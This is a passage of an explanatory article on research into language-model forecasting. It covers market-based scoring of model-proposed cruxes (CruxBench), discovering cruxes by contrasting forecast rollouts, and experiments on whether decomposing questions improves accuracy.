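At a 13.1% risk, the supplier expects to make $830 and should agree. If it could wait to see whether the airline kept its credit line, it would refuse if the airline lost the line and otherwise agree, making an average of $4,400. Its expected profit would rise to $3,080, so the answer is worth up to $2,250.

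If a bankruptcy would cost the supplier only $20,000, the sale remains worthwhile even at a 25% risk, so the credit-line crux has a decision value of zero, although its VOI has not changed. A grounded fleet would raise the risk to 60% and make the supplier refuse the sale. Learning whether the fleet will be grounded is therefore worth $80, even though its VOI is only a quarter of the credit-line crux's.

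## Testing model-proposed cruxes against market prices

If people are betting on an ultimate question, the price should move when an informative crux resolves. Dai and colleagues built CruxBench on this idea. They asked eight language models for cruxes on questions that had traded on a prediction market, and measured how far the price moved when each crux resolved. Three models did slightly better than random timing.

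### How the test works

The ultimate questions came from Polymarket, a large prediction market. Dai and colleagues narrowed 108,101 markets to 293 that had already resolved. They excluded sports, cryptocurrency and weather, and kept only one market per event. They also required each market to have run for at least 60 days and had at least $10,000 in trades. For each market, they randomly picked one period of up to 30 days that started no earlier than September 2025 and ended at least three days before the market resolved. They left out periods in which the price stayed within ten points of 0% or 100%.

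Each model used the question and up to ten earlier news articles to propose one crux that would resolve within the period. The models had no web search, and each had a training cutoff or release date before September 2025, so they should not have had information about what happened next.

The cruxes had no betting markets of their own, so another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched the news to find whether each one resolved "yes" or "no", and when. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked the times and gave cruxes settled by the same event the same time. When the researchers checked about 20 cruxes per model by hand, they agreed with both the answer and the time in 92.6% of cases. Unresolvable cruxes scored zero, so a model could not gain by asking vague questions.

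For the other cruxes, Dai and colleagues averaged the price of the ultimate question over the 24 hours before the crux resolved and over the 24 hours after. They scored each crux by the KL divergence between the two averages. Polymarket's quoted price can change without a trade, so they gave less weight to prices with little trading around them.

### Why a single outcome is not enough

Suppose the invented airline had its own market, and the price of bankruptcy rose from 13.1% to 25% when the airline lost its credit line. The divergence is 0.074 bits, but this one price movement is not enough to calculate the crux's VOI, which also depends on how likely each answer was. If the chance of losing the line was 30%, keeping it would have lowered the price to 8%, and the VOI is 0.035 bits. If the chance was only 5%, keeping it would have lowered the price to about 12.5%, and the VOI is 0.004 bits.

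Averaging solves this problem. Out of 100 airlines in the first situation, about 30 would lose their credit lines, and their cruxes would score 0.074 bits each. The other 70 or so would keep their credit lines, and their cruxes would score 0.019 bits each. The average is 0.035 bits, which is the VOI, and calculating it this way doesn't require an estimate of P(C). The questions don't need to be alike, because each crux's expected score equals its own VOI. The average therefore measures a model's cruxes as a group, but the score of any one crux may be far from its VOI.

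The method needs five assumptions:

1. The market price is the traders' probability for the ultimate question.
2. The price before a crux resolves equals the average of the prices that could follow, weighted by their chances.
3. The price change around the resolution comes from the crux.
4. Each answer turns up in the data as often as its true probability implies.
5. The questions are independent enough for errors to average out.

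Dai and colleagues tested the second assumption on 2,088 resolutions, sorted into ten groups by starting price. In every group, the average price after resolution was within one percentage point of the average before. But prices that moved only because of unrelated news would also pass this test, so the result does not support the third assumption, which is the most doubtful of the five.

### A narrow lead over random timing

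| Source of the crux | Score in bits | 95% interval | Average price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 | 2.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 | 2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 | 2.0 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 | 2.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 | 1.9 points |
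| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 | 1.9 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 | 1.9 points |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 | 1.9 points |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 | 13.1 points |

Random timing is the average score a crux would get if it resolved at a random hour in the period. The last row uses the highest-scoring hour in each period. No model could reach that ceiling, because some of the largest movements came from noise or unforeseeable events. Dai and colleagues did not score any human-written cruxes, so we don't know how much of the gap a skilled human would close.

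For scale, a price that moves from 50% to about 57% scores 0.016 bits, and one that moves from 50% to about 55% scores 0.007. The average price changes are much smaller than these because most of the score comes from a few large movements. One question, on whether the South Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, accounts for about an eighth of GPT-5.4's total.

Only the top three models significantly beat random timing, with p below .01 for Opus and below .05 for Gemini and GPT-5.4. Reber and colleagues also describe the best model's lead as narrow. The significance tests were one-sided, and Dai and colleagues did not correct for testing eight models. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by eight. Gemini's and GPT-5.4's results would then no longer be significant, and Opus's would be only if its exact p-value, which the paper doesn't give, is below .00625.

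The result also depends on the scoring formula. The fall in entropy has the same expected value as the KL divergence, but when Dai and colleagues scored the cruxes by the fall in entropy, no model significantly beat random timing. Opus still came first, but GPT-5.4 only equalled random timing and GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from last place to fourth. The researchers prefer KL divergence because it usually varies less, as it did in 78 of their 121 simulated settings. In the airline example, the two possible KL scores are 0.074 and 0.019 bits, whereas entropy would rise by 0.25 bits or fall by 0.16, so the average of a small sample of entropy scores could be far from the true average. The entropy results may therefore be too imprecise to detect a real advantage, but they still weaken the evidence for one.

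The models are also hard to tell apart. The interval for Opus overlaps with that for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ends in 2021. The published tests compare each model only with random timing, but all eight models worked on the same markets, so comparing them question by question might reveal differences that the separate intervals don't show.

The best evidence that ability matters is that more capable models tended to score higher. Scores correlated at 0.90 (p < .01) with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, and at 0.76 with the accuracy (Brier score) of the models' own forecasts on the same questions. Noise alone would be unlikely to produce correlations this strong. Still, there were only eight models, and their scores are not fully independent, since models that propose the same crux get the same score. Newer models also know more about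 recent events, an advantage that ten articles may not offset, although Gemini came second with a training cutoff of January 2025.

### How wording decides the score

In the Louvre case, the market probability that any of the stolen jewels would be returned by 31 December rose from about 24% to about 43% when French authorities announced two arrests on 25 October 2025.

| What had to happen for a "yes" | Models | Score in bits |
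|---|---|---|
| An arrest, or in some versions an identification, a charge or a recovered jewel | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.135 |
| An arrest and a formal charge | DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.002 |
| The recovery of a jewel | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0002 |
| A jewel appearing for sale | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.0002 |

DeepSeek's crux was almost the same as Opus's, with a similarity of 0.92 out of 1 on an automatic text comparison. But DeepSeek's version depended on the charges, which came after the price had moved, and this cut its score by a factor of about 60.

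CruxBench compares prices just before and just after a crux resolves, so the score reflects only what traders had not yet worked out. DeepSeek's question could therefore score 60 times lower without being 60 times less informative in the ordinary sense. Someone who learned on 21 October that police would arrest and charge a suspect by mid-November would also have learned that an arrest was coming. The lower score is partly fair for someone using a tree as an early warning, because the arrest question provides nearly the same information four days sooner.

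Small differences in wording can also change how a crux resolves. In 24% of closely similar pairs, one crux resolved "yes" and the other "no". About a third of these pairs also relied on different kinds of source, such as official statistics for one and news reports for the other.

On the NewJeans question, loosely worded questions scored higher than specific ones. The group had been in a contract dispute with its label, ADOR, and the price jumped on 12 November with the announcement of its return. GPT-5.4's question was whether either side would announce formal talks on resuming group activities, or say that such talks were scheduled. Llama 3.3's was whether the group or its members would make any public statement about their plans for 2025. The announcement settled both questions, so each scored 0.502 bits. The questions from Gemini and DeepSeek were about more specific activities, such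 as concert dates, that did not follow by the deadline, and they scored 0.0007 bits.

A crux's content therefore affects its score only through its resolution date. Any question that happens to resolve on the day of big news gets full credit, even if its answer has little to do with that news.

### Other reasons for a price to move

Economists who measure how events affect share prices have long had this difficulty. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011) warn in *How Prediction Markets Can Save Event Studies* that the results of such studies depend on the time window the researcher chooses and how likely the event seemed beforehand. Dai and colleagues averaged prices over windows ranging from one hour to 48 hours. The ranking of the models remained stable except over the shortest windows, where brief fluctuations may have had more influence.

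Traders can move a price without any public news. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, found 44,976 price movements of at least five percentage points in 2024 and 2025 that came with concentrated, one-sided trading. Some of those traders may have had private information, but a crux that resolved on the same day would be credited with the movement whether they did or not. CruxBench's markets could also be thinly traded, since a period needed only a little over $1,000 of trades to qualify.

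Comparing the models with random timing allows for ordinary fluctuations of this kind and leaves 0.009 bits for Opus that random movement does not explain. According to *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, the beliefs of someone who updates correctly move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls. Meaningless back-and-forth adds movement without reducing uncertainty, so comparing the two gives a rough check on whether prices were mostly jittering. At random hours in CruxBench, the average KL divergence was 0.007 bits and the average fall in entropy was 0.009, so jitter does not seem to have inflated the scores much. Neither comparison accounts for separate news that tends to arrive at the same time as a crux's answer, such as when police announce an arrest and also say where the jewels might be.

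Other errors make the scores too low. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) found that when a rumour came before a report, share prices moved mostly around the rumour and little around the report. Suppose the airline's troubles with its bank leaked out over several weeks, and the price of bankruptcy had already reached 24% when the bank formally withdrew the credit. The withdrawal would then move the price only to 25%, and would score 0.0004 bits instead of 0.074.

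"No" answers have a similar problem. About 64% of the cruxes resolved "no" because the event had not happened by the deadline. Traders can anticipate this, so they lower the price a little each day that passes without an arrest or an announcement. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), which analyses trading across Polymarket, points out that the price of a contract with a deadline reflects both whether and when an event will happen. By the final day of the period, little of the price change may be left for the 24-hour averages to detect. A crux that is useful mainly for reassurance will therefore score badly, even if that reassurance is worth having.

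### Giving forecasters the answers

Dai and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the timing problem. Three smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini) forecast each ultimate question as of the first day of the period, using the same news articles. They then forecast it again after being told one crux and how it would turn out.

When the forecasters had the answers to Opus's cruxes, their average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176, about an 11% reduction in error. Given one question that resolved "yes" and one that resolved "no", the chance that they assigned the higher probability to the "yes" question also rose, from 69% to 73%.

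This is direct evidence that the answers were useful, but it doesn't show how much the choice of crux contributed. Cruxes from all eight models improved the Brier score, including those from models that did not beat random timing. Any fact from up to a month in the future might help a little, and the experiment had no comparison with facts chosen at random. The improvement tended to be larger for models with higher CruxBench scores, but the correlation of 0.65 is below the roughly 0.71 needed for significance at the 5% level with eight models. GPT-5.4 fits this pattern poorly, since its cruxes came third on market movement but improved the Brier score only modestly and didn't help in telling the questions apart. Dai and colleagues read its high-scoring cruxes and found that many concerned announcements or stated intentions, which can move a market without being strong evidence about the final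 outcome.

Cruxes resolved "yes" 32.4% of the time when the ultimate question did, and 29.5% of the time when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. For the top three models the difference was 11 to 12 points, though it was not significant for any of them individually. This comparison probably understates the connection, because a "yes" to some cruxes makes a "yes" to the ultimate question less likely, and cruxes that point in opposite directions cancel out in the average. For example, Opus asked whether NewJeans would appeal against a court ruling that favoured the group's label, and a "yes" would presumably have made a return less likely.

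### From 30 days to several decades

CruxBench covers a much shorter period than the questions for which the Forecasting Research Institute designed conditional trees. The earliest periods began in September 2025 and all the markets had resolved by late March 2026, so every crux came less than seven months before the answer to its ultimate question. Over so short a period, a model can do well by predicting the next month's news. Finding an event in 2030 that would change a forecast for 2100 may take a different kind of knowledge, so a model that is good at one may not be good at the other.

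Market prices can't easily test the longer task. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) notes that markets with more than six months to run are less liquid, and few people would tie up money until 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the same point about bets that take fifty years to pay, and adds that researchers favour short-term questions because they want results soon. The follow-up survey that McCaslin and colleagues propose for 2030 would come closer to testing the longer task.

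CruxBench also has models propose only one crux at a time. A tree needs several distinct cruxes, and a model that is good at finding the month's most newsworthy event might propose five versions of it.

The models in the test are no longer the newest. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Potash tested for coherence, have no CruxBench scores, and nobody appears to have published a later run. The existing 293 questions would not be a fair test for them because their training data may include the outcomes. Dai and colleagues say the method would work on live markets but leave that to future work.

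Scoring individual cruxes would require good estimates of P(C) and P(U|C), and Dai and colleagues say they have no principled way to get them. Language models might eventually provide these estimates. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Its staff expected results from a new conditional forecasting benchmark within a few months.

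## Whether models can name what their own forecasts depend on

Dai and colleagues measured whether a crux's answer changed traders' beliefs. Researchers can also test whether a crux matters to the model's own forecast, without a market and without waiting for events to resolve. Reber and colleagues asked models to predict where repeated forecasts of the same event would disagree, then compared the predictions with the actual disagreements. The two had little in common, but some of the reasons for this mismatch matter less for question trees than for explaining a model's reasoning.

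### Uncertainty within a forecast and between forecasts

The cruxes in a conditional tree are future events, whereas Reber and colleagues look for factual questions whose answers differ across a model's rollouts. The invented airline's credit line is a good crux for a tree, but it would not be a crux in their sense if every rollout gave the same probabilities for it.

Suppose instead that half of the rollouts assume the airline owns its planes and the other half assume it leases them. This could explain why their forecasts differ, but the answer is already in the airline's accounts. Many of the cruxes the researchers found were settled facts like this. For a basketball game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers (made its opponents lose the ball before they could shoot) in a game it had already played.

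### Three ways to find the cruxes

Reber and colleagues compared three procedures:

1. **Asking in advance.** A model predicts the cruxes without seeing any rollout.
2. **Reading one rollout.** A model reads a single rollout, chosen at random, and lists the factual premises that its forecast depends on.
3. **Contrasting many rollouts.** A model reads two rollouts at a time, lists the factual questions on which they take different sides, and records which side each one took. It does this for every pair.

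The third procedure includes pairs of rollouts that reach the same conclusion, because they may do so for different reasons. One rollout might pick a team because it expects few turnovers, while another expects many turnovers but picks the team for its rebounding. The "discovered" cruxes from this procedure served as the standard for judging the other two procedures, but nobody checked that changing the answer to a discovered crux would change the forecast.

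The forecasts came from two sources. The first was 59 games in the American college basketball tournament, forecast in March 2026 before the tournament began. A model with web search wrote three scouting reports on each team, from the viewpoints of a traditional analyst, a statistician and a specialist in matchups. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, wrote a rollout for each combination of one report per team, which gave nine rollouts and 36 pairs of rollouts per game. The same model predicted the cruxes and extracted them. When predicting the cruxes, it could read all six reports.

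The second source was 15 Metaculus questions, including the one about Frontier Airlines. Each question had 30 rollouts (29 in one case), which gave up to 435 pairs per question. Each rollout made its own web searches, so rollouts could disagree because they had found different evidence. GPT-5 nano wrote the rollouts, and GPT-5.4 mini extracted the discovered cruxes. GPT-5.4 predicted cruxes from the text of the question alone.

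### Why raw overlap misleads

Two cruxes can be the same question in different words. In the main analysis, Reber and colleagues counted two cruxes as the same if resolving one would necessarily resolve the other. They drew 25 cruxes at random from each list and compared every pair with a *reranker*, a model that scores how well one text matches another. Software then grouped similar cruxes into clusters, with an average of about 20 clusters per game and five per Metaculus question.

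The *overlap* is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both lists. It depends heavily on cluster size, because a crux alone in its cluster cannot count as shared. Suppose a model predicts four cruxes for the airline, and contrasting its rollouts produces another four. The table shows two ways the eight cruxes might cluster.

| Clusters | Overlap | Average overlap after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
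| Cash (two predicted, two discovered), plus four cruxes on their own | 1 of 5, or 20% | 19% |
| Fuel prices (three predicted), a rival's collapse (three discovered), cash (one of each) | 1 of 3, or 33% | 76% |

The last column is a baseline that keeps the same clusters but randomly assigns the labels "predicted" and "discovered" to the eight cruxes. A cluster of four then has a 34/35 probability of containing both labels, a cluster of three has 6/7, and a cluster of two has 4/7. In the first row, 20% is the highest possible overlap. The second row has a higher overlap, but its lists are mostly about different things.

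Reber and colleagues write that the models did worse than a random shuffle, which does not mean they did worse than guessing. The shuffle mixes the real cruxes from both lists, so a predicted list would match the baseline only if it resembled another sample of discovered cruxes. A list of irrelevant questions would probably share no clusters at all.

### How the predictions compared

| Source of the forecasts | Source of the cruxes | Overlap | Baseline |
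|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball games | Predicted in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball games | One rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus questions | Predicted in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus questions | One rollout | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The predicted cruxes fell below their own baseline in 55 of the 59 basketball games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus questions. For Frontier's bankruptcy, the predicted and discovered lists overlapped by only 8.3%. In the basketball games, two random halves of the discovered list overlapped 3.4 times as much as the predicted and discovered lists did, so variety among the discovered cruxes can't be the only reason for the low overlap.

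Cruxes from one rollout came much closer to the baseline than the predicted cruxes did. To prevent the rollout from matching itself, the researchers removed any discovered crux that came from a pair containing it. Against this reduced list, the single-rollout cruxes were 6.4 points below their baseline in the basketball games, while the predicted cruxes were 26.8 points below theirs. On Metaculus, the single-rollout cruxes did not differ significantly from the baseline. Some of this advantage may come from the wording of the prompt, which was almost the same as the one for contrasting pairs. One rollout also missed most of the discovered cruxes in the basketball games, where only 28.6% were in a cluster with one of its cruxes, compared with a baseline of 37.8%.

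### Why the predictions missed

The predicted cruxes were vaguer than the discovered ones, but this doesn't seem to explain why they scored below the baseline. For Iowa State's game, one predicted crux was whether free throws would become a decisive factor. In the basketball games, 91% of discovered cruxes stated a specific value, such as the 23 turnovers, compared with 32% of predicted ones. When Reber and colleagues asked for specific values, 97% of the predicted cruxes included one. The gap below the baseline narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the baseline fell, and the overlap stayed at about 17%.

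The gaps were still 26 to 36 points under stricter and looser definitions of "the same crux". In a repeat of the basketball test, three open models (Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss 120B) each made the forecasts and predicted the cruxes. All three fell 7 to 16 points below the baseline. Models were at best slightly better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than those of another model, with an average advantage of about one point.

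The lists also relied on different kinds of evidence. When a model wrote out the evidence behind each basketball crux, about 75% of the statements for discovered cruxes mentioned a season statistic, rank or record, compared with 11% for predicted ones. This is partly because the test gave the rollouts different scouting reports, which sometimes differed even on Iowa State's record for the season. The 23 turnovers appear in the traditional analyst's report, so a rollout with another report may not have had that figure. A tree needs questions about what will happen, and the question about free throws is closer to that than a dispute over an old score, but it is too vague to resolve.

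The prompts may also have contributed. All five basketball prompts asked for uncertain factors on which analysts would disagree, and none mentioned the model's own forecasts. One required at least one factor from each of six categories, including coaching and psychology. Only one of the 11 Metaculus prompts asked the model to imagine forecasts by copies of itself. The test scored a random sample of 25 predicted cruxes, even though several prompts had asked for a ranking by importance. It did not separately examine the highest-ranked cruxes, which are the ones someone building a tree would use.

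On Metaculus, the model predicting the cruxes lacked the rollouts' search results. The rollouts about Frontier Airlines cited the restructuring of Spirit Airlines, a rival, and Frontier's Altman Z-score, a measure of bankruptcy risk calculated from a company's accounts. The predictor could have named these only if it had learned about them in training. The rollouts also contained mistakes that the predictor had no basis for predicting. For example, one rollout, written on 1 March 2026 and published in full, used as evidence the claim that Frontier had not filed for bankruptcy by 1 May, which was still two months away.

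The size of the gap is uncertain. Replacing only the model that extracted the basketball cruxes changed the gap by 11 points, and drawing a new set of predictions for Metaculus changed it by about 10. The researchers checked the reranker's matches against another language model's judgments but not against people's. The other model found 34 matches in 2,000 pairs. Only three of these were between a predicted and a discovered crux, which is too few to show how well the reranker recognizes the matches that determine the overlap.

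### Whether a better model would do better

The basketball predictor was a small model. The Metaculus predictor, GPT-5.4, costs about 40 times as much per token as the model that wrote the forecasts, but it still fell well short of the baseline, though it did not have the search results.

Two studies of a related skill, editing a input just enough to change the model's own answer, disagree about how much ability helps. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on film reviews and pairs of sentences that they had first classified. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on a similar task with data about incomes, house prices and heart disease, and found no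 clear relationship between general ability and performance.

The models that Mayne and colleagues tested usually changed their predictions by making far larger edits than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house's features so that the model would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house with the most rooms and floors in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little, and their average success rate on the income data fell from 97% to 36%.

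These studies concern single predictions rather than differences between rollouts, but the same errors would harm a question tree. A model that doesn't know at what point its forecast would change might choose a crux that would certainly matter but is unlikely to happen, such as "the airline loses all its credit", or it might choose a cut too small to change its forecast.

### Turning disagreements into nodes

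Contrasting rollouts could still supply candidate questions for a tree. A system would run the forecaster many times on the ultimate question, extract the points on which the runs disagree and group the paraphrases. If a question already has an answer, the system could look it up and give it to the forecaster. It would give questions about the future dates and resolution criteria, estimate their probabilities and rank them by VOI.

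*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that does something like the lookup step. A supervising model identifies disagreements among ten forecasts, searches for information to settle them and produces a final forecast. Its Brier score was 0.1125, compared with 0.1168 for a supervisor that did not search. The comparison doesn't show whether targeting the disagreements is better than just searching more.

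The ranking step is necessary because a disagreement may have no effect on the forecast. Reber and colleagues count every crux equally, so their results don't show whether the predicted lists missed important cruxes or trivial ones. They leave weighting by VOI to future work. Because they recorded which side of each crux a rollout took, comparing the average forecasts on the two sides would be a quick check. Suppose the average forecast of bankruptcy is 8% in the 18 rollouts that assume the airline will keep its credit line and 20% in the 12 that assume it will lose it. The credit line probably matters, but the second group may also have assumed that fuel would be expensive, which could explain part of the difference. Asking for P(U|C) and P(U|not C) directly would be a better test.

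Contrasting rollouts can't reveal an event that is missing from every rollout, such as a pilots' strike, or one that every rollout treats the same way. A system should therefore also ask for cruxes in advance, which is cheap. For one basketball game, Reber and colleagues put the cost at about 1.2 cents for asking in advance, 0.13 cents for reading one rollout, and 6 to 8 cents for contrasting all 36 pairs. For Metaculus, the contrasts cost about $62 in total, or $4 per question. These figures exclude the cost of generating the rollouts, which the researchers did not record. In each Metaculus rollout, the model made six calls with web search before estimating any probabilities.

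Matching can become the larger problem, because the number of pairs of cruxes grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of rollouts. Comparing all the discovered cruxes for one Metaculus question would take about a million judgments. The reranker needs an estimated 86 times less compute than a language model judge, and sampling 25 cruxes per list reduces the work further. But a system that builds trees could not discard most of its candidates at random.

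Extracting cruxes from each rollout separately and pooling them takes 30 calls for 30 rollouts instead of 435. In the basketball games, a pooled list overlapped with the discovered cruxes by 28.2%, close to its baseline of 30.8%. The system would then need another step to find which pooled premises the rollouts disagree about.

It is not clear how many rollouts are enough. In the basketball games, the median number of distinct cruxes rose from four with two rollouts to 28 with nine, with no sign of levelling off. In a demonstration, Reber and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, make 30 forecasts of whether the price of using the top AI models would halve by the end of 2027, and found 86 distinct cruxes. Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study spent 20 minutes per question, and at that rate one person would need almost 29 hours to rate all 86.

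## Whether breaking a question down improves accuracy

Almost 29 hours of rating cruxes would be worth the effort if it made the forecast of the ultimate question more accurate. Breaking a question down could do this in three ways:

1. Subquestions can lead a forecaster to information that a general search would miss.
2. Forecasts of the subquestions can serve as extra input to a forecaster who still judges the main question directly.
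3. A formula can calculate the answer from the parts and replace the direct forecast.

For the invented airline, asking about the credit line might lead a forecaster to read the loan agreement. Estimating a 30% chance of losing the line might then affect the forecaster's judgement about bankruptcy. Alternatively, the forecaster could replace the direct estimate of 10% with the calculated 13.1%. Experiments with language models give some support for using subquestions to guide research and inform judgement, but their results conflict on whether calculating the answer from subquestions improves accuracy.

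### How errors build up

Carlsmith put the first five steps of his argument about power-seeking AI at 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40%, which multiply to 5.4%. Suppose these figures are exactly right, and another forecaster is off by five percentage points on each.

| Errors in the five estimates | Calculated probability |
|---|---|
| All five points too low | 3.3% |
| None | 5.4% |
| All five points too high | 8.4% |
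| Each equally likely to be too high or too low | 5.4% on average, with a typical error of 1.2 points |

When the errors are all too high or all too low, they compound, and the forecaster's answer is off by 2 or 3 points. When they are independent, some cancel, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The calculation would then be more accurate than any direct forecast with a typical error above 1.2 points. But one person or model usually estimates every step, and someone who worries too much about AI in general will probably give estimates that are too high for all five.

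Two other mistakes make a chain's answer too low. A forecaster may estimate the later steps without assuming that the earlier ones happened, which makes their probabilities too low if the steps tend to happen together. The forecaster may also leave out other routes to the outcome, whose probability has to be added because a single chain covers only one.

Errors affect the result less when the formula averages over branches, as the law of total probability does. If the forecaster's P(C), P(U|C) and P(U|not C) for the airline are each typically off by five points, and the errors are independent, the calculated chance of bankruptcy is typically off by about 3.9 points. But if both conditional forecasts are five points too high, the calculated chance is also five points too high.

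### Experiments with people

Studies of people have found mixed results from breaking questions down. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, compared direct estimates of quantities with estimates built from parts. Decomposition helped most when people could barely guess the quantity, and it could make estimates less accurate when they already had a fair idea of the answer. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer?*, asked for probability distributions instead of single figures and found that decomposition improved neither accuracy nor calibration.

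Breaking a question down helps only if people know more about the parts than about the whole. A question about 2100 is hard to answer directly, but it is not obvious that anyone knows more about the chance of a weak response to an AI disaster than about the chance of extinction.

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) found that people underestimate how much a tree leaves out, a problem that applies to any tree. Participants saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start, with a last branch for all other problems, and estimated how often each branch would be the cause. Some saw a version without several major branches. They should have added the share of the missing branches to "all other problems", but they added far too little, and experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

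The opposite error arises when a tree names too many parts. In the same research, people gave a branch a larger total share when the diagram split it in two. Naming a possibility brings it to mind and makes it seem more likely, which psychologists call *unpacking*. For example, a forecaster might give 7% to everything else that could bankrupt the airline, but 3% each to a strike, a crash, a lawsuit and a jump in fuel prices, or about 12% in total. Zhu and Griffiths found a similar excess when they added up language models' separate estimates.

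In a conditional tree, a crux C and "not C" together cover every possibility, so omitting another crux doesn't invalidate the probability calculation, but it can distort the estimates used in it. Someone judging the chance of bankruptcy if the airline keeps its credit line may consider only the other cruxes in the tree, and a model may do the same when a prompt lists those cruxes.

### Subquestions as research and extra input

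Bosse and colleagues used 500 of their automatically written questions to test whether subquestions help a strong model forecast. For each question, an agent wrote three to five subquestions. The researchers instructed it to write subquestions that differed from each other and had uncertain answers, and warned it that the "colleagues" who would forecast them did not know the main question. These colleagues were GPT-5 agents, which researched and forecast each subquestion. Gemini 3 Pro then forecast the main question using both this material and the original research.

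Hiding the main question prevents the agents from adjusting a subforecast to suit the answer they expect. It also limits them to estimating P(C). No step in this design estimates P(U|C), so the main forecast cannot be calculated from the subforecasts. Gemini had to judge how much each subforecast mattered, and its prompt included advice against anchoring on them too much.

With subquestions, the Brier score improved from 0.141 (95% interval 0.122 to 0.161) to 0.132 (0.115 to 0.149). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions did better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold even on a one-sided test. The error fell by about 6%, compared with about 11% when Dai and colleagues told models how cruxes had turned out.

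The gain came entirely from better *calibration*, meaning that events given a 30% chance happened closer to 30% of the time. The calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. *Refinement*, which measures how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't, got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. Gemini's ordinary forecasts had a calibration error of 0.013 on the full set of 1,499 questions, so its forecasts on these 500 questions may have been unusually easy to improve.

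We also can't tell what caused the gain. The agents researched the subquestions two days after the main questions, and the subquestions added research and computation. Bosse and colleagues did not test how accurate the forecasts would have been if the agents had spent the same extra effort on the main question, or if Gemini had seen the new research without the subforecasts.

A result from Yuan and colleagues suggests that related questions may add little accuracy once a system makes good use of repeated runs. They trained a model to revise forecasts after reading the estimates and reasoning from earlier runs, including runs on related questions. This improved accuracy by 9.3%. The improvement was still 8.9% in a version without the related questions, but only 2.7% in a version without the written reasoning. The related questions did make the forecasts much more consistent with each other.

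### Decomposition without new information

A simpler method is to tell a model to break the question down before it answers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, using 100 questions that resolved in December 2024 and four models from that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second study tested longer prompts on six models. None of the prompts in the table supplied research. The intervals are rough ones calculated from the reported test statistics, and they are not adjusted for the number of prompts tested.

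| Instruction | Change in Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time decomposition | −0.008 | −0.019 to 0.003 |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | −0.004 to 0.018 |
| Fermi estimate (rough estimates of the parts) | +0.008 | −0.002 to 0.018 |
| Conditional odds (second study) | +0.023 | 0.012 to 0.034 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 0.019 to 0.041 |

None of the three decomposition prompts significantly changed accuracy. The interval for event decomposition excludes a gain as large as the 0.009 that Bosse and colleagues found with added research, but the interval for time decomposition does not.

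Telling the models to reason in a Bayesian way clearly made their forecasts worse. Their forecasts were an average of 19.9 points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 points under the plain prompt, so the models became more confident without any new information. Prompts about how often similar events had happened gave small improvements of 0.011 to 0.014, but these were significant only in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models.

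The conditional-odds prompt, which superforecasters had written for ForecastBench, comes closest to a question tree. The model gives its odds for the event (U), lists two or three statements (C) that would change those odds if true, gives new odds for each, and then makes a final forecast. The prompt elicits P(U) and P(U|C) but not P(C) or P(U|not C), so the model has no basis for weighting the imagined cases. The average forecast was 50% with this prompt, compared with 45% for the plain prompt in the first study, and considering only cases where each statement is true may have raised it. The loss of accuracy was significant in the main analysis (p = .01 after correction) but not in the simpler one.

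These models are all old, and newer ones reason at length before answering without being told to. The second study included two models that already did this, o1 and o1-mini, and the researchers again found no prompt that reliably helped.

### Starting from a formula

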